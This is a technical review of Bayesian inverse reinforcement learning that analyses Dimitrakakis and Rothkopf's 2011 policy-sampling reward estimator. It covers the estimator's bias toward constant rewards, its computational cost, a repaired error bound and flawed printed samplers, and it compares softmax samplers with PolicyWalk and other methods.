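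The same effect gives ρ₁ and ρ₂ different posterior probabilities, even though they rank all policies identically because halving ρ₁ and adding 0.25 to both states gives ρ₂. "Always stay" has half as much loss under ρ₂ as under ρ₁, so ρ₂ has a higher posterior probability (0.236 compared with 0.178).

The advantage of near-constant rewards is easier to see with a finer list of candidates. Suppose the candidates cover every way of dividing a total reward of 1 between A and B, with all divisions equally likely. Rewards that differ by less than 0.1 between the two states make up a tenth of the candidates. With κ = 2, these rewards receive 43% of the probability under "always stay" and 28% in the posterior. Under "always stay", the probability density grows without limit as the difference approaches zero, because the smallest tolerances put all their probability on narrow ranges around the constant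 reward, and these ranges shrink with the tolerance.

How much this matters depends on the use of the posterior. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf choose the policy with the highest expected utility, which in a known environment means planning for the mean reward. Here the mean is (0.631, 0.369), so the best policy is to go to A. ρ₃ doesn't affect this choice, because it adds the same amount to the expected value of every policy. Someone who planned for the most probable reward instead would use ρ₃ and have no reason to prefer any policy. A 55% probability of indifference would also mislead a researcher studying a subject's motives, one of the applications Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had in mind.

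### Changing the weights or the candidates

Giving ρ₃ a smaller base weight is only a partial remedy. With a tenth of the weight of each of the other candidates, ρ₃ still has a posterior probability of 0.352, almost level with ρ₂ at 0.355. However small its weight, its probability stays above 0.316. This is because ρ₃ is the only candidate compatible with "always stay" when the tolerance is below 0.5, so its share of the compatible set's total weight is always 1 for that policy.

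Other ways of choosing a reward avoid indifference by favouring large differences between policies. Kim and colleagues' rule compares the demonstrators with a baseline policy. If the agent starts in A and the baseline acts at random, the demonstrator's advantage is 0.5 under ρ₁, 0.25 under ρ₂, zero under ρ₃ and −0.5 under ρ₄, so the rule selects ρ₁. The heuristics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also favour a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. These rules have the opposite bias to the 2011 estimator, since they favour a strong preference for A over a mild one even though the demonstration is equally consistent with both.

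One could instead remove differences of scale before comparing the candidates, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) does to measure the distance between rewards. Its method first gives the same standard form to rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which includes adding a constant. It then divides each standard form by its size, except that a constant reward's standard form is zero and is left unchanged. In the example, this would merge ρ₁ and ρ₂ into one candidate, make ρ₄ its exact opposite and reduce ρ₃ to zero, which is easy to identify and exclude. The estimator would then compare a preference for A with a preference for B, and neither could gain an advantage from having a smaller scale.

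Rescaling cannot fix another problem with the example. Suppose rewards depend only on the state and all divisions of the total reward between the two states are equally likely. Then "go to A" is optimal for half of the divisions and "go to B" for the other half, while "always stay" is optimal only for the equal split. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, identify a milder form of this imbalance in a common prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Some policies are more likely than others to be optimal under this prior, even though it looks neutral. They propose priors that give every deterministic policy the same chance of being optimal.

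In this problem, it would help to let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. We could then replace ρ₃ with a reward of 1 for staying in either state and 0 for moving, which describes an agent that avoids effort. Under this reward, "always stay" is strictly optimal and "go to A" has a loss of 1. The posterior probabilities become 0.250 for ρ₁, 0.308 for ρ₂, 0.408 for avoiding effort and 0.034 for ρ₄. Avoiding effort is now the most probable explanation, but unlike indifference, it leads to a prediction that could fail. If the agent later moved from B to A, the probability of avoiding effort would fall to 0.034.

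### When no candidate qualifies

Removing ρ₃ without replacing it leaves losses of (0, 0, 1) for "go to A" and (1, 0.5, 1) for "always stay". When the tolerance is below 0.5, which has probability 0.632, no candidate is compatible with "always stay", so the formula is undefined for that policy. Only the remaining 0.368 of the probability can be divided among the three candidates.

One convention ignores the lost 0.632 and normalises once, after adding the rows. "Go to A" contributes 0.477, 0.477 and 0.045 to ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₄, and "always stay" contributes 0.045, 0.278 and 0.045. Dividing the column totals by their sum of 1.368 gives posterior probabilities of 0.382, 0.552 and 0.066. The other convention rescales each row to sum to one before averaging the rows. The "always stay" row becomes 0.123, 0.755 and 0.123, and the posterior probabilities are 0.300, 0.616 and 0.084.

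Dropping the lost probability lowers the probability of "always stay" from 1/2 to 0.27, although the demonstration contains no evidence against that policy. This method assumes that the true reward is on the list. Rescaling each row keeps the policy's probability at 1/2, but assumes that an agent following it must be at least 0.5 from optimal in its worst state.

Neither assumption suits a list that is missing a plausible reward, such as avoiding effort. In that case, reporting the lost probability is more informative. Here it is half of 0.632, or 0.316, so nearly a third of the combinations of policy and tolerance have no explanation on the list.

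### The effect of κ

Only the product of κ and the loss enters the calculation, so raising κ from 2 to 10 has the same effect as multiplying every reward by five. Karlsson used a rate of 10 for rewards that also added up to one. It expresses a belief that the demonstrator is very good, with a 99% chance that the loss is below 0.5, compared with 63% at κ = 2. The posterior probabilities change as follows:

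| Candidates and convention | κ | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ρ₃ | ρ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0.178 | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.034 |
| All four | 10 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.665 | < 0.001 |
| Without ρ₃, lost probability dropped | 2 | 0.382 | 0.552 | – | 0.066 |
| Without ρ₃, lost probability dropped | 10 | 0.497 | 0.503 | – | < 0.001 |
| Without ρ₃, each row rescaled | 2 | 0.300 | 0.616 | – | 0.084 |
| Without ρ₃, each row rescaled | 10 | 0.251 | 0.748 | – | 0.001 |

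With all four candidates, greater confidence in the demonstrator makes indifference (ρ₃) more probable, because the smaller tolerance leaves it as almost the only explanation for "always stay" and hardly changes the three-way tie under "go to A". The probability of ρ₃ approaches 2/3 as κ grows. As κ approaches zero, every candidate becomes compatible with every policy, and all four probabilities approach 1/4. Tuning κ can't correct the result, since ρ₃ ranks first at every value in between.

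Without ρ₃, the choice of convention matters more as κ grows. If the lost probability is dropped, "always stay" has almost no influence at κ = 10, and the posterior is split almost evenly between ρ₁ and ρ₂. If each row is rescaled instead, "always stay" keeps half the influence, and nearly all of that goes to ρ₂, the candidate under which it loses least. The difference between the two posterior probabilities for ρ₂ grows from 0.06 to 0.24.

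## What the estimator costs and how accurate it is

The two-state problem needed only eight losses, all simple enough to work out by hand. In general, K sampled policies and N candidate rewards require K × N losses, each comparing two value functions over all S states.

### Planning and policy evaluation

The optimal values V* depend on the reward but not on the sampled policy, so the estimator solves one planning problem per candidate reward. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives a running time for value iteration proportional to |A|S² log(1/((1 − γ)e)) / (1 − γ), where e is the error. Planning therefore gets slower as γ approaches 1. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) shows that value iteration can be this slow. In its three-state example with γ = 0.95, value iteration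 selects the wrong action for the first 58 sweeps.

A sampled policy's own values depend on both the policy and the reward. The recursion for V(s; π) is a system of S linear equations:

(I − γP) V = r

Here P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, I is the identity matrix, and r lists the expected immediate reward in each state. Littman and colleagues note that solving the system from scratch takes on the order of S³ steps. The matrix I − γP doesn't depend on the reward, so one can factorise it once per policy into a lower and an upper triangular matrix and reuse the factors for all N rewards. If a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one step, the factorisation takes about S³/3 steps. Each reward then takes about S² steps, because a triangular system can be solved one unknown at a time.

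For 1,000 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, 2,500 candidates and 10,000 policies, the main costs are:

| Task | Number of steps | Total (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, 66 sweeps per reward | N × 66 × \|A\|S² | 0.66 |
| One factorisation per policy | K × S³/3 | 3.3 |
| Values of every policy under every reward | K × N × S² | 25 |
| Sorting each row of the loss matrix | K × N × log₂ N | 0.0003 |

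The total is about 29 trillion steps. Evaluating the policies without reusing the factors would take about 8,300 trillion steps. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the steps needed for planning to about 9 trillion and leaves the other rows unchanged.

Sampling policies does not reduce the planning needed for a given list of candidate rewards. A softmax model could score the same 2,500 rewards after only the planning step, with about a fortieth of the computation. The 2011 estimator can only be more efficient if it needs fewer candidates for the same accuracy, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf ran experiments to test whether it does.

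Evaluating the policies takes less computation if every reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as "is in the kitchen" or "is carrying something". A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so one can compute its value for each feature once and combine these values using each candidate reward's weights. With ten features, this reduces the 25 trillion steps in the table to about 0.35 trillion, and factorisation becomes the largest part of the computation.

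### Summing over thresholds row by row

Once the loss matrix is complete, a literal implementation of equation 4.6 can take more computation than all the earlier steps combined. For every policy, the equation sums over the merged list of K × N thresholds. In the example, this list has 25 million entries, so 10,000 policies require 250 billion threshold evaluations. If each evaluation also checks which of the 2,500 candidates qualify, the total is 625 trillion steps.

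Almost all of this work is unnecessary, because thresholds from other rows don't affect the result. The algorithm given earlier uses only the N losses in each row, but it updates every qualifying candidate at every threshold, which can take about N²/2 steps per row. A running total removes this inner loop:

```
for each policy i:
    sort the candidates so that loss(1) ≤ ... ≤ loss(N)
    W(r) = total λ of candidates 1 to r, for every r
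    G = 0
    previous = 0
    for r = N down to 1:
        current = exp(−κ loss(r))
        G = G + (current − previous) / W(r)
        add λ(r) × G / K to the probability of candidate r
        previous = current
```

W(r) is the total weight of the candidates that qualify just above the r-th loss. G accumulates the probability per unit of weight from that loss upwards. For equally weighted candidates with losses of 0, 1 and 3 and κ = 1, G is 0.017, 0.176 and 0.808 after successive passes through the inner loop. These are the probabilities found earlier for C, B and A. Ties need no special treatment because they add zero to G. The row-by-row repair first subtracts the row's smallest loss from every loss in the row.

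Sorting takes about N log₂ N steps per row and the two passes take a few times N, so the whole sum takes on the order of K N log N steps. In the example, sorting takes about 280 million steps, a negligible part of the total.

### The bound on sampling error

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the error from using K policies instead of the whole policy posterior. It applies to a finite set of rewards with values between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't define the estimated value function precisely, but the proof works if it is a posterior mean. For example, one might want the expected value V(s) of some fixed plan, averaged over the reward posterior. Let g(s, πᵢ) be the plan's value in state s averaged over the rewards compatible with πᵢ, weighted as before. The exact answer V(s) is the average of g(s, π) over the policy posterior, and the estimate V̂(s) is its average over the K sampled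 policies. Theorem 1 then states that

E[max over s of |V(s) − V̂(s)|] ≤ (2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded draws is likely to be from its expectation. Each g(s, πᵢ) lies between 0 and b = 1/(1 − γ), so for any single state and any t > 0,

P(|V(s) − V̂(s)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kt²/b²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

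t = b √(ln(2/δ) / (2K))

The error is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ, and at most b otherwise, so the expected error is at most t + δb. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf choose δ = 2/√K. Then ln(2/δ) is ½ ln K, so t equals b × ½√(ln K)/√K and δb equals 2b/√K. Adding these gives the bound in the theorem.

The guarantee is weak for practical values of K. In the five-state chain that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used in their experiments, γ is 0.95, so values can range from 0 to 20. With 10,000 policies, the bound on the expected error is 0.70. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 584,000 policies.

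### A gap in the proof

The argument above covers one state at a time, but the theorem is about the worst state. In their proof of Corollary 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fix a single state, apply Hoeffding's inequality, and then state the result for the maximum over all states. The last step doesn't follow, because a sample of policies that gives an accurate average in one state may give an inaccurate one in another.

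A union bound repairs it. The probability that at least one state has an error above t is no more than the sum of the S separate probabilities, or 2S exp(−2Kt²/b²). Repeating the calculation with this extra factor of S and the same δ gives

E[max over s of |V(s) − V̂(s)|] ≤ (2 + √(½ ln S + ¼ ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With K = 10,000 and γ = 0.95, the corrected bound is 0.75 for five states and 0.88 for 1,000. The number of states has little effect because the bound depends on it only through a logarithm.

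One can do better by bounding the expected maximum directly. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves that if N random errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their largest absolute value is at most σ√(2 ln(2N)) on average. The errors don't have to be independent, which matters here because the same sampled policies determine the values in every state. Hoeffding's lemma gives σ = b/(2√K), and there is one error for each of the S states, so

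E[max over s of |V(s) − V̂(s)|] ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2S) / (2K))

With 10,000 policies, this bound is 0.21 for the five-state chain and 0.39 for a problem with 1,000 states, both below the 0.70 that the original theorem gives. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires about 46,000 policies for the chain and 152,000 for the 1,000-state problem. The new bound also implies that Theorem 1 is true as printed, for any K, when there are at most 1,490 states. The theorem therefore holds for the problems in the paper, although its proof is flawed.

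Even the improved bound is pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible values, not how much they vary in practice. The standard error is a better guide, and can be estimated by dividing the standard deviation across the K rows by √K. In the two-state problem, the constant reward ρ₃ had a probability of 0.322 under one policy and 0.782 under the other, so the standard deviation is 0.23. With only 100 sampled policies, the standard error of its posterior probability would be 0.023.

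### A finite list of rewards

Theorem 1 treats the N candidates as the complete set of possible rewards. If they stand in for a continuous space, sampling more policies makes the estimate more precise for those N candidates but doesn't reduce the error from replacing the space with them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to an infinite set, and suggest that it could be extended with an ε-net and smoothness conditions.

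An ε-net is a finite list that has a member within distance ε of every point in a space. Since ε already denotes the optimality threshold, let h be the distance, measured as the largest difference between two reward functions in any state and action. For a reward with one unknown parameter between 0 and 1, candidates at h, 3h, 5h and so on are enough, which takes about 1/(2h) of them. With d parameters, using every combination takes

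N ≈ (1/(2h))^d

No other arrangement can use substantially fewer candidates. Each candidate covers at most a cube with sides of length 2h and volume (2h)^d, so filling a space of volume 1 takes at least (2h)^(-d) candidates. If every state-action pair has its own reward, d is S|A|. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) derives the same growth for such rewards, with log N proportional to S|A| log(1/h).

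The choice of h depends on how errors in the reward affect the losses. Changing every reward by at most h changes the value of any policy, and the optimal value, by at most h/(1 − γ). A loss is the difference between the optimal value and a policy's value, so it changes by at most 2h/(1 − γ). Keeping this change within 0.1 at γ = 0.95 requires h = 0.0025, or 200 values per parameter, which gives 40,000 candidates for two parameters and 320 billion for five. Allowing errors of up to 1 in the losses reduces the number for five parameters to 3.2 million.

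The 2011 algorithm draws candidate rewards at random from a prior, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space, but it does need candidates inside R(ε, π), the set of rewards for which a sampled policy is ε-optimal. This set can be extremely small. Suppose a policy is exactly optimal only under the constant reward, as is typical of policies drawn from a Dirichlet posterior. Its loss is proportional to the reward's distance from constant, so halving ε halves the width of the set in every direction. If each state has one reward and the rewards sum to one, there are S − 1 directions, and once ε is small, each halving shrinks the set's share of a uniform prior by a factor of 2^(S − 1). This factor is 16 for five states and more than 500,000 for twenty.

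An accurate answer can therefore require far more candidates at small thresholds than at large ones. A proof for continuous rewards would also need smoothness conditions, because an error of 2h/(1 − γ) in the losses has the same effect as a small change in the threshold, which near ε = 0 can make the compatible set many times larger. Karlsson's experiments test the effect of N.

### A wrong prior on optimality

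Increasing K and N doesn't correct a poor choice of β. However, the effect of β is bounded when some candidate qualifies at every positive threshold, for instance because the list includes a constant reward. The posterior probability of any group of rewards is then an average of numbers between 0 and 1 over thresholds drawn from β. Replacing β with another prior changes this average by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same set of thresholds.

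For exponential priors with rates κ and 2κ, this difference is 0.25. Getting κ wrong by a factor of two could therefore change a reward's posterior probability by up to 25 percentage points. For rates of 2 and 10, the limit is 0.53, although in the two-state problem this change moved the probability of ρ₃ by only 0.11.

### Approximate planning

Errors in V* carry over directly to the losses. If value iteration starts from zero and all rewards are positive, it approaches V* from below, so stopping early makes the losses too small. Even small errors can give different probabilities to candidate rewards that should be tied. With κ = 10 and only two candidates, equally weighted and both with a true loss of zero, an error of 0.01 in one loss changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.548 and 0.452.

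Littman and colleagues give a stopping rule for value iteration. If the largest change in any state's value during a sweep is below e(1 − γ)/(2γ), the resulting policy is within e of optimal in every state. For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this threshold is about 0.00026. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it, finds an optimal policy. But *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) notes that each of its rounds takes more operations than a sweep of value iteration, because it includes solving a system of linear equations.

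Reducing planning error takes much less computation than reducing sampling error. At γ = 0.95, 45 more sweeps of value iteration cut the planning error by a factor of ten, whereas cutting the sampling error by the same factor takes a hundred times as many policies.

### What happens with unlimited data

With unlimited data from every state, the sampled policies become identical, so one gives the same answer as 10,000. If the demonstrator never visits some states, the sampled policies still differ there, so the number of policies sampled, K, affects the answer.

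The reward posterior remains spread out. Some of this spread is unavoidable, which is why *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) aims to recover the whole set of compatible rewards instead of just one. But the 2011 estimator also assigns probabilities within that set, and these depend on β and λ however much data there is. If several rewards make the demonstrator exactly optimal, their posterior probabilities stay in the same ratio as their base weights.

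An imperfect demonstrator makes the problem worse. Suppose that the true reward in the two-state problem is ρ₁, the strong preference for A, and that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy with c = 4. The demonstrator then picks the better action with probability 0.881 in both states. This policy has losses of 0.119 under ρ₁, 0.060 under ρ₂, zero under ρ₃ and 0.881 under ρ₄. With equal base weights and unlimited data from both states, the posterior probabilities are:

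| κ | ρ₁ (true) | ρ₂ | ρ₃ | ρ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.411 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.674 | < 0.001 |

The probability of ρ₁ is low at κ = 10 because the demonstrator's loss is smaller under ρ₂ and ρ₃. A badly calibrated prior isn't the cause, since the average threshold under that prior is 0.1, close to the demonstrator's true loss of 0.119. Excluding the constant reward ρ₃ and rescaling the row would give ρ₁ a probability of 0.275 and ρ₂ a probability of 0.724.

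If c were known, a softmax model would identify ρ₁ from the same data, because under ρ₂ the demonstrator would pick the better action only 73% of the time. If c were unknown, the model could not distinguish ρ₁ with c = 4 from ρ₂ with c = 8, but it would still reject indifference and the preference for B.

Planning for the posterior mean reward still gives the right behaviour, as it did after the short demonstration. At κ = 10, the mean reward is 0.607 in A and 0.393 in B, so the agent goes to A and stays there.

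## Sampling policies compared with sampling rewards: the 2011 experiments

Unlike the 2011 estimator, which samples policies first, most Bayesian methods draw a candidate reward, calculate how an agent with that reward would behave, and compare the prediction with the demonstrations. The two 2011 papers by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf contain three samplers that draw rewards first, all based on the softmax policy. Their experiments compare these samplers with older methods, including PolicyWalk, the sampler from Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper. The estimator that samples policies appears in one set of experiments.

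### Weighting draws from the prior

The simplest of the three samplers, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call MRP-MC, draws rewards without using the demonstrations and corrects for this afterwards. For a single task, the procedure is:

```
for k = 1 to K:
    draw a reward from the reward prior
    draw an inverse temperature c from a gamma prior
    compute Q* for this reward, and from it the softmax policy
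    w(k) = product, over all observed steps, of the
           probability of the observed action under this policy
divide each w(k) by the sum of all the weights
```

The posterior mean of any quantity is then estimated by its weighted average over the K draws. This is importance sampling, which represents one distribution by weighted draws from another. The estimate approaches the true posterior mean as K grows, but K may have to be enormous because each weight has one factor for every observed action.

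Suppose a demonstrator takes the better of two actions nine times in ten. One draw predicts exactly this frequency, and another predicts eight times in ten. Each observed action multiplies the ratio of the first draw's weight to the second's by only 1.037 on average, but the first draw has 6.3 times the weight of the second after 50 actions and 93 million times after 500.

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It equals K if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that it is approximately K/v, where v is the prior average of the squared weight divided by the square of the prior average weight.

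For example, take five states with two actions each, and a prior under which every probability q of the better action is equally likely, independently in each state. If the demonstrator makes one mistake in 10 visits to a state, the weight of a draw contains the factor q⁹(1 − q) for that state. The average of this factor over q is 1/110, and the average of its square is 1/3,990. This makes v equal to 110²/3,990, or 3.03, for one state and 3.03⁵, or about 256, for all five. Longer demonstrations with the same rate of mistakes give:

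| Total steps | v for one state | Draws needed per effective draw |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.03 | 256 |
| 500 | 9.42 | 74,000 |
| 5,000 | 29.7 | 23 million |

With K = 10,000, a 50-step demonstration leaves about 39 effective draws. After 500 steps, one draw usually has most of the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also bound the mean squared error in estimating any quantity between −1 and 1 by 4v/K. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 after 500 steps would therefore take about 30 million draws.

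Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use a different criterion and reach a similar conclusion. They prove that the required number of draws is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how much the data have changed the distribution. For the 500-step demonstration, this is about 35,000 draws. They also warn against judging convergence by the variance estimated from the same draws, because the weights may look even when every draw has missed the rewards that fit best.

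In the example, each state has its own independent unknown. The problem is less severe when a few numbers determine the whole reward. It is much worse when MRP-MC handles several tasks, because it weights each round by the product of the probabilities of all the demonstrations. Twenty independent tasks with 50 steps each would need 256²⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, draws per effective draw. One could avoid this by drawing many rewards for each task within a round and averaging their likelihoods before multiplying across tasks, since the tasks are independent once the round has fixed the priors.

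The policy-first estimator doesn't need these weights because it draws each policy directly from the policy posterior. Every draw counts equally, however long the demonstration is. But its task is also easier, because its posterior over rewards stays spread out even with unlimited data, whereas the softmax posterior narrows and so becomes harder to find by drawing from the prior.

### A random walk with proposals from the prior

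A Metropolis-Hastings sampler is a form of MCMC. From the current reward and inverse temperature, which together make up a point x, it proposes a new point x′ with probability density g(x′ | x). It then either moves there or stays at x. The posterior f is the long-run distribution of the walk if, between any two points, the walk moves equally often in both directions:

f(x) g(x′ | x) A(x → x′) = f(x′) g(x | x′) A(x′ → x)

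Here A is the probability of accepting a proposal. Making the larger of the two acceptance probabilities equal to 1 gives

A(x → x′) = min{1, f(x′) g(x | x′) / [f(x) g(x′ | x)]}

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw their proposals from the prior, so g(x′ | x) is simply p(x′). The posterior f(x) is P(D | x) p(x) / P(D). After substitution, both prior densities and P(D) cancel:

A(x → x′) = min{1, P(D | x′) / P(D | x)}

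The sampler always accepts a proposal that fits the demonstrations at least as well as the current point. If the proposal makes the demonstrations half as probable, the sampler accepts it half the time.

The algorithm printed in the final paper doesn't follow this rule. It divides each likelihood by the prior density before taking the ratio. Since the proposals already come from the prior, the division cancels the prior's influence, and the walk samples from a distribution proportional to the likelihood alone. Suppose reward A has a prior probability of 0.9 and reward B has 0.1, and the demonstration has probability 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B. The correct posterior probabilities are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The printed rule gives 0.25 and 0.75, as if the priors were equal.

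An earlier draft by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis correctly compares the likelihoods alone, but has "max" where the rule should have "min". As written, it would accept every proposal and return the prior. The final paper also gives the correct ratio when it adapts Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, so the errors may be only in the printed algorithms.

If the code did divide by the prior density, this would have affected the experiments only through the inverse temperature c. The reward prior was uniform, so dividing by it changes nothing. The prior on c was a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, whose density is exp(−c), and dividing by that would give c a flat prior. If some range of rewards makes every observed action strictly optimal, the likelihood for those rewards approaches 1 as c grows, so the resulting posterior cannot be normalized.

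Drawing proposals from the prior also fails with long demonstrations, for the same reason that the weights of MRP-MC collapse. In the five-state example with 500 steps, a walk that has reached a typical posterior point would accept only about one proposal in 40,000. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found that their Metropolis-Hastings sampler made few moves when the demonstrations were very long, because the likelihood was sharply peaked.

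### Proposals near the current reward

A walk can move more often if its proposals stay close to a reward that already fits. The hybrid Gibbs sampler of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis does this indirectly. Gibbs sampling draws one group of unknowns at a time, conditional on the others. Here the agent receives a reward of 1 in each state with some unknown probability, and 0 otherwise. The sampler alternates between drawing the unseen sequence of 0s and 1s that the agent received, given the current probabilities, and updating the probabilities, given that sequence. If the sequence has k ones in n visits to a state, the sampler proposes a new probability for that state from a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, which is the uniform prior updated on those outcomes. It accepts or rejects the proposal using the likelihood ratio above.

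After 100 visits to a state with a reward probability of 0.5, a typical proposal changes that probability by about 0.07. In a state without visits, the sampler still draws the proposal from the whole prior. The sampler also produces a distribution over the rewards that the agent received, which may interest someone studying behaviour, but it relies on a strong assumption about how rewards vary from one visit to the next.

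PolicyWalk, from Ramachandran and Amir, takes small steps explicitly. It moves over a grid of rewards and keeps track of the policy that is optimal for the current one:

```
pick a reward on the grid and find its optimal policy
repeat:
    pick a neighbouring reward at random
    compute the action values of the current policy
    under the new reward
    if some action now beats the policy's own choice:
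        update the policy by policy iteration,
        starting from the current one
    move to the new reward with probability
    min{1, its posterior density / the current density}
```

Testing whether the current policy is still optimal saves computation, because the action values of a fixed policy are comparatively quick to compute. If no action in any state has a higher value than the policy's choice, the policy is still optimal and no planning is needed. Otherwise, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, and a few rounds of policy iteration find it.

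Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs to approach the posterior grows only with the square of the number of states. The guarantee holds only if the largest possible reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. They argue that this is not really a restriction, because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. But their likelihood depends on the product of the reward and the confidence parameter α, their equivalent of c, so shrinking the rewards while holding α fixed describes a noisier demonstrator, whose actions carry less information.

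Their proof also uses the number of states to bound a sum with one term per observed action, so it covers demonstrations with about as many steps as there are states. Even then, the bound contains a very large constant, which is e⁸⁰, or more than 10³⁴, for five states, five observed actions, γ = 0.95, α = 1 and rewards of at most 1/5. PolicyWalk may converge much faster than the bound implies, but the theorem gives no practical reason to expect it.

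PolicyWalk was still in use in 2025, when *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used it in one environment to decide which demonstrations to request next. The paper replaces the grid walk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to propose long moves that are still likely to be accepted. For an environment with a separate random reward in every state, it uses the faster ValueWalk of Bajgar and colleagues, which samples mainly in the space of Q-values.

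### The chain task

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf first tested their samplers on Chain, a standard problem with five states, using γ = 0.95 and a Dirichlet prior on rewards. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learning program that took a random exploratory action 1% of the time. This makes the test harder for softmax models, because an agent exploring at random makes large mistakes as often as small ones. Ramachandran and Amir's assumptions explicitly exclude such a demonstrator.

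Each method's score was the loss of its recommended policy, averaged over 1,000 runs. This score adds up the gaps in all states, while the policy loss in the loss matrix uses only the gap in the worst state. Among the softmax samplers, a single Metropolis-Hastings walk did slightly better than several parallel walks or MRP-MC.

The policy-first estimator and MRP-MC reached about the same loss as the number of samples grew, but the policy-first estimator was slower by a large constant factor. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf attribute this to the sum over thresholds in equation 4.6. If they implemented the sum as printed, summing row by row would have removed much of the extra time, but they would still have had to evaluate every policy under every candidate reward.

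Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf report, without showing the results, that the policy-first estimator was much more efficient when demonstrations were very long, because it samples directly from the policy posterior. In the five-state example above, making the demonstration ten times longer multiplies the draws that MRP-MC needs by about 300 but barely changes the computation per sampled policy, so a constant-factor overhead matters little when demonstrations are very long.

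The two methods had similar losses with many samples, but their posteriors over rewards may still have differed. Each method outputs the best policy for a mean reward, and very different posteriors can lead to the same policy. In the two-state problem, the policy-first estimator assigned indifference a probability of 55%, and its output policy was still to go to A.

### Random problems and mazes

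The other 2011 paper tested the softmax samplers on a wider range of problems but did not include the policy-first estimator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generated random problems and mazes. In the random problems, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. In the mazes, an action succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. The demonstrator always followed a softmax policy, so its behaviour matched the samplers' assumptions.

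Each sampler drew 10,000 points and discarded the first 2,000, in case the walk was still moving away from a poor starting point. The results are averages over 100 randomly generated environments, with the same demonstrations for every method. The draft's figures cover inverse temperatures from 0 to 20, demonstrations of up to 5,000 steps and environments with 10 to 200 states.

| Method | Loss compared with the demonstrator's |
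|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | Lower in all settings |
| Hybrid Gibbs | Sometimes lower, but less consistently |
| MWAL | About the same, never lower |
| PolicyWalk | No better on average, often much worse |
| Linear programming | No better on average, often much worse |

Ng and Russell developed the linear-programming method, and Syed and Schapire developed MWAL, a game-theoretic method that guards against the worst case. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest that this focus on the worst case kept MWAL from improving on the demonstrator, although in principle it could. They suspect that implicit assumptions about the environment and the optimality of the demonstrator's policy hurt the linear-programming method's performance.

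A softmax demonstrator is easy to beat when c is low because it keeps making random mistakes, whereas the learner follows the best policy for the inferred reward without noise. In the two-room flat, a learner that works out only which room is better has no loss. More impressively, Metropolis-Hastings did significantly better than even a nearly optimal demonstrator.

The reviewers pointed out that summing the losses over all states may bias the score, since weighting the states differently could change the ranking. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that the policies from their Metropolis-Hastings sampler were strictly better than the others, so the sampler would rank first under any weighting.

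The gap between the two new samplers is harder to explain. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis presume that the Gibbs sampler did worse because it also had to estimate the sequence of rewards. But in their model the agent's actions do not depend on that sequence, so averaging over it leaves the posterior over reward functions unchanged. Two samplers with the same prior and likelihood should then give the same posterior once they have converged. A lasting difference suggests that at least one had not converged after 10,000 draws, or that the code did not match the model.

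### Why PolicyWalk did badly

In the random problems, longer demonstrations improved the baselines less than they improved the new samplers, so poor estimates of the demonstrator's policy can't explain the baselines' results. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis believe that PolicyWalk did badly because of its "very restrictive prior", meaning the joint distribution over policies and rewards implied by making the likelihood proportional to the exponential of the summed Q* values.

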